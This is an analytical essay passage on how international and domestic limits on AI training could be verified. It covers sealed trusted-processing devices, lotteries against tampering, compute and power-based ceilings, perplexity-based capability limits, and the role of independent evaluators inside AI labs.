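Operators don't want to hand over recordings or weights, and verifiers don't want to rely on the operator's summary of them. A possible compromise is trusted processing, in which a sealed device receives the raw data and releases only the kind of answer both sides agreed on beforehand. Arms control researchers have designed similar devices that measure a warhead but show inspectors only a green or red light, because the full measurement could reveal the design.

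Kimpson's monitor would suit such a device. It reduces about a million measurements from each five-second window to 25 numbers, combines these into one score and compares the score with a threshold. If the device released one yes or no every second, it would send out

*86,400 bits = 10,800 bytes*

a day, or about 324 kilobytes a month, far below RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes. The answers would still reveal when something unusual happened, though a daily summary could hide the exact time.

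Processing the data beside the chip may be necessary anyway because there is so much of it. At Kimpson's recording rate, one probe produces about 35 gigabytes a day, so probes on 32,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 terabytes a day. No owner of a secure site would let that much data out, and few verifiers could store it.

The harder problem is that both sides have to trust the same device. The operator may suspect that it secretly stores or transmits data, while the verifier may suspect that it always gives the answer the operator wants. Examining it after use is difficult because the operator won't let the verifier take away a device that has handled secrets, and a verifier who leaves it behind can't be sure that nobody altered it.

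A lottery before installation can help protect against tampering. The two sides build ten identical devices from a published design and draw one by lot to install. Experts from both sides then take the other nine apart. If someone has rigged one of the ten, it has a one in ten chance of being installed, and otherwise it is among the nine that the experts examine. The lottery fails if all ten contain the same hidden flaw, for example in a processor too complicated for anyone to examine fully.

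A device that compares a power reading with a threshold can be simple enough to examine, but a computer that repeats training jobs needs modern GPUs, which only a few companies can make. If the chips come from one side's country, the other side has to rely heavily on trust. Repeating jobs gives the most detailed evidence, but it is probably the hardest channel to get two rival states to accept.

Cryptography may eventually reduce this dependence on a shared device. An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the weights. But a proof about declared work, like rerunning a declared job, does not show what else the chips did.

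People can also review secret evidence and report their conclusions publicly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

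Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could see how much evidence was missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement. That can work for a company and the public of a friendly country. It would be much harder to find an evaluator whom both the American and Chinese governments would trust with the same secrets.

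### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If inspectors lose a camera recording, they can often measure the plutonium again, because it still exists after being used or moved. Computation leaves no material to measure, and a chip that trained a forbidden model last week looks the same as one that sat idle. Every gap in the record is therefore like a gap in the records of spent fuel that has been buried in rock, where inspectors can no longer measure it, except that the verifier can still repeat jobs for which the operator kept the data.

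Chips also change tasks much faster than nuclear plants do. Removing fuel from a reactor and hiding the traces may take days, so an inspector who arrives at random might interrupt it. A GPU can switch from serving a model to training one in seconds. Random visits to a data center are useful for counting chips and checking seals, but only continuous monitoring can show how the chips are used.

The product also differs, because model weights can be copied. A verifier might confirm that all the chips at a site are idle while a copy of the finished model runs in another country. Destroying a model is also hard to verify, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

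The amount of computing needed to train an equally capable model keeps falling as developers find more efficient methods, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is fixed. If the required computing halved every year, then after three years 12,500 chips could do what once took 100,000. A treaty limit expressed in operations would have to fall at the same pace, so the parties would need to renegotiate it repeatedly.

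The last difference is legal. IAEA inspectors have a right to enter a plant under an agreement that the state has accepted, and no inspectorate has such a right for AI. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the terms leave the companies to police themselves. The United States has also taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, but a hotline would not create inspection rights.

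Supporters of verification reply that computation may be invisible, but chips and electricity are not. In July, when staff at several AI companies called for tools that would make a slowdown possible, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favored a deal resembling nuclear arms control. The scale of the largest training runs supports this view. A former US rule required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would need

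*10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 8 million seconds*

or about 93 days. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would draw 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Newer chips are several times faster, but the run would still take thousands of them.

The number of chips also sets a ceiling that doesn't depend on what the operator says about them:

*most operations possible = number of chips × top speed × time*

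This is a good reply, though it supports some limits better than others. A verifier who has found every chip can enforce a limit on how many chips a country or company has or connects together. Enforcing a limit on how the owner uses them depends on weaker evidence from power readings and repeated jobs. The first kind of limit is also blunter, since it restricts services nobody wants to ban. Neither kind works if the declaration omits a large stock of chips.

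### What the limits proposed in late 2026 would need

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They presented this as a starting point for shared standards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

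OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text before developers train it further for particular tasks. The score comes from the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

*perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(probability)*

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower scores are better.

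Trusted processing suits this measure well because it only has to release one number. The company would deposit a fingerprint of the weights, and the verifier would then supply text that the company had never seen. A trusted computer would run the model on the text and release the score, or only whether it was past the limit. The fingerprint has to come before the text for the same reason as at a plutonium plant. A company that knew the text in advance could train the model on it or submit a different model.

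The test can't rule out that the company has a better model elsewhere. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for the company's chips and how it used them. Measuring perplexity therefore doesn't replace monitoring computation, although perplexity may be a better basis for the limit itself. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to the amount of computing alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

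Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Kaplan also noted that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is graded, so a limit on perplexity alone could lead companies to put more effort into that stage.

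A verifier would therefore have to measure reinforcement learning too, but the published experiments provide little evidence on how to do so. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson recorded ordinary training, in which the model learns from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates a lot of text, so its power use may partly resemble that of serving users. Recording that stage would be a sensible next experiment.

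Companies could start by publishing how they divide their chips among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this, with independent evaluators inside the company to check the figures. The result would resemble a material balance, with total chip-hours on one side and training, serving, experiments and idle time on the other. Without independent meters, though, the evaluators would only be checking the company's records against each other.

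Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on such evaluators more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling them the key step for making commitments verifiable and comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed writing them into law, together with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Evaluators with an employee's access could notice things that meters don't record, such as a change in research plans. But they would also be insiders at sites where security specialists want as few insiders as possible.

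Evaluators of this kind seem the better choice within one country, where the government can vet them and the courts can punish a leak. Between rival countries, neither side is likely to give the other's experts the same access as an employee, and a simple sealed meter would be easier to accept. In his plan for global coordination, Amodei acknowledges that compliance is hard to verify, but most of the plan's detail concerns domestic steps.

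The wording of a limit also determines how hard it is to check. OpenAI has reported that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. A power monitor could help confirm that all training at a known site had stopped, but not that a pause covering only the most capable models was being followed, because it doesn't show which model the chips are training. Negotiators who want a limit that rivals can verify may therefore have to accept a broader and more expensive one than safety alone would require.
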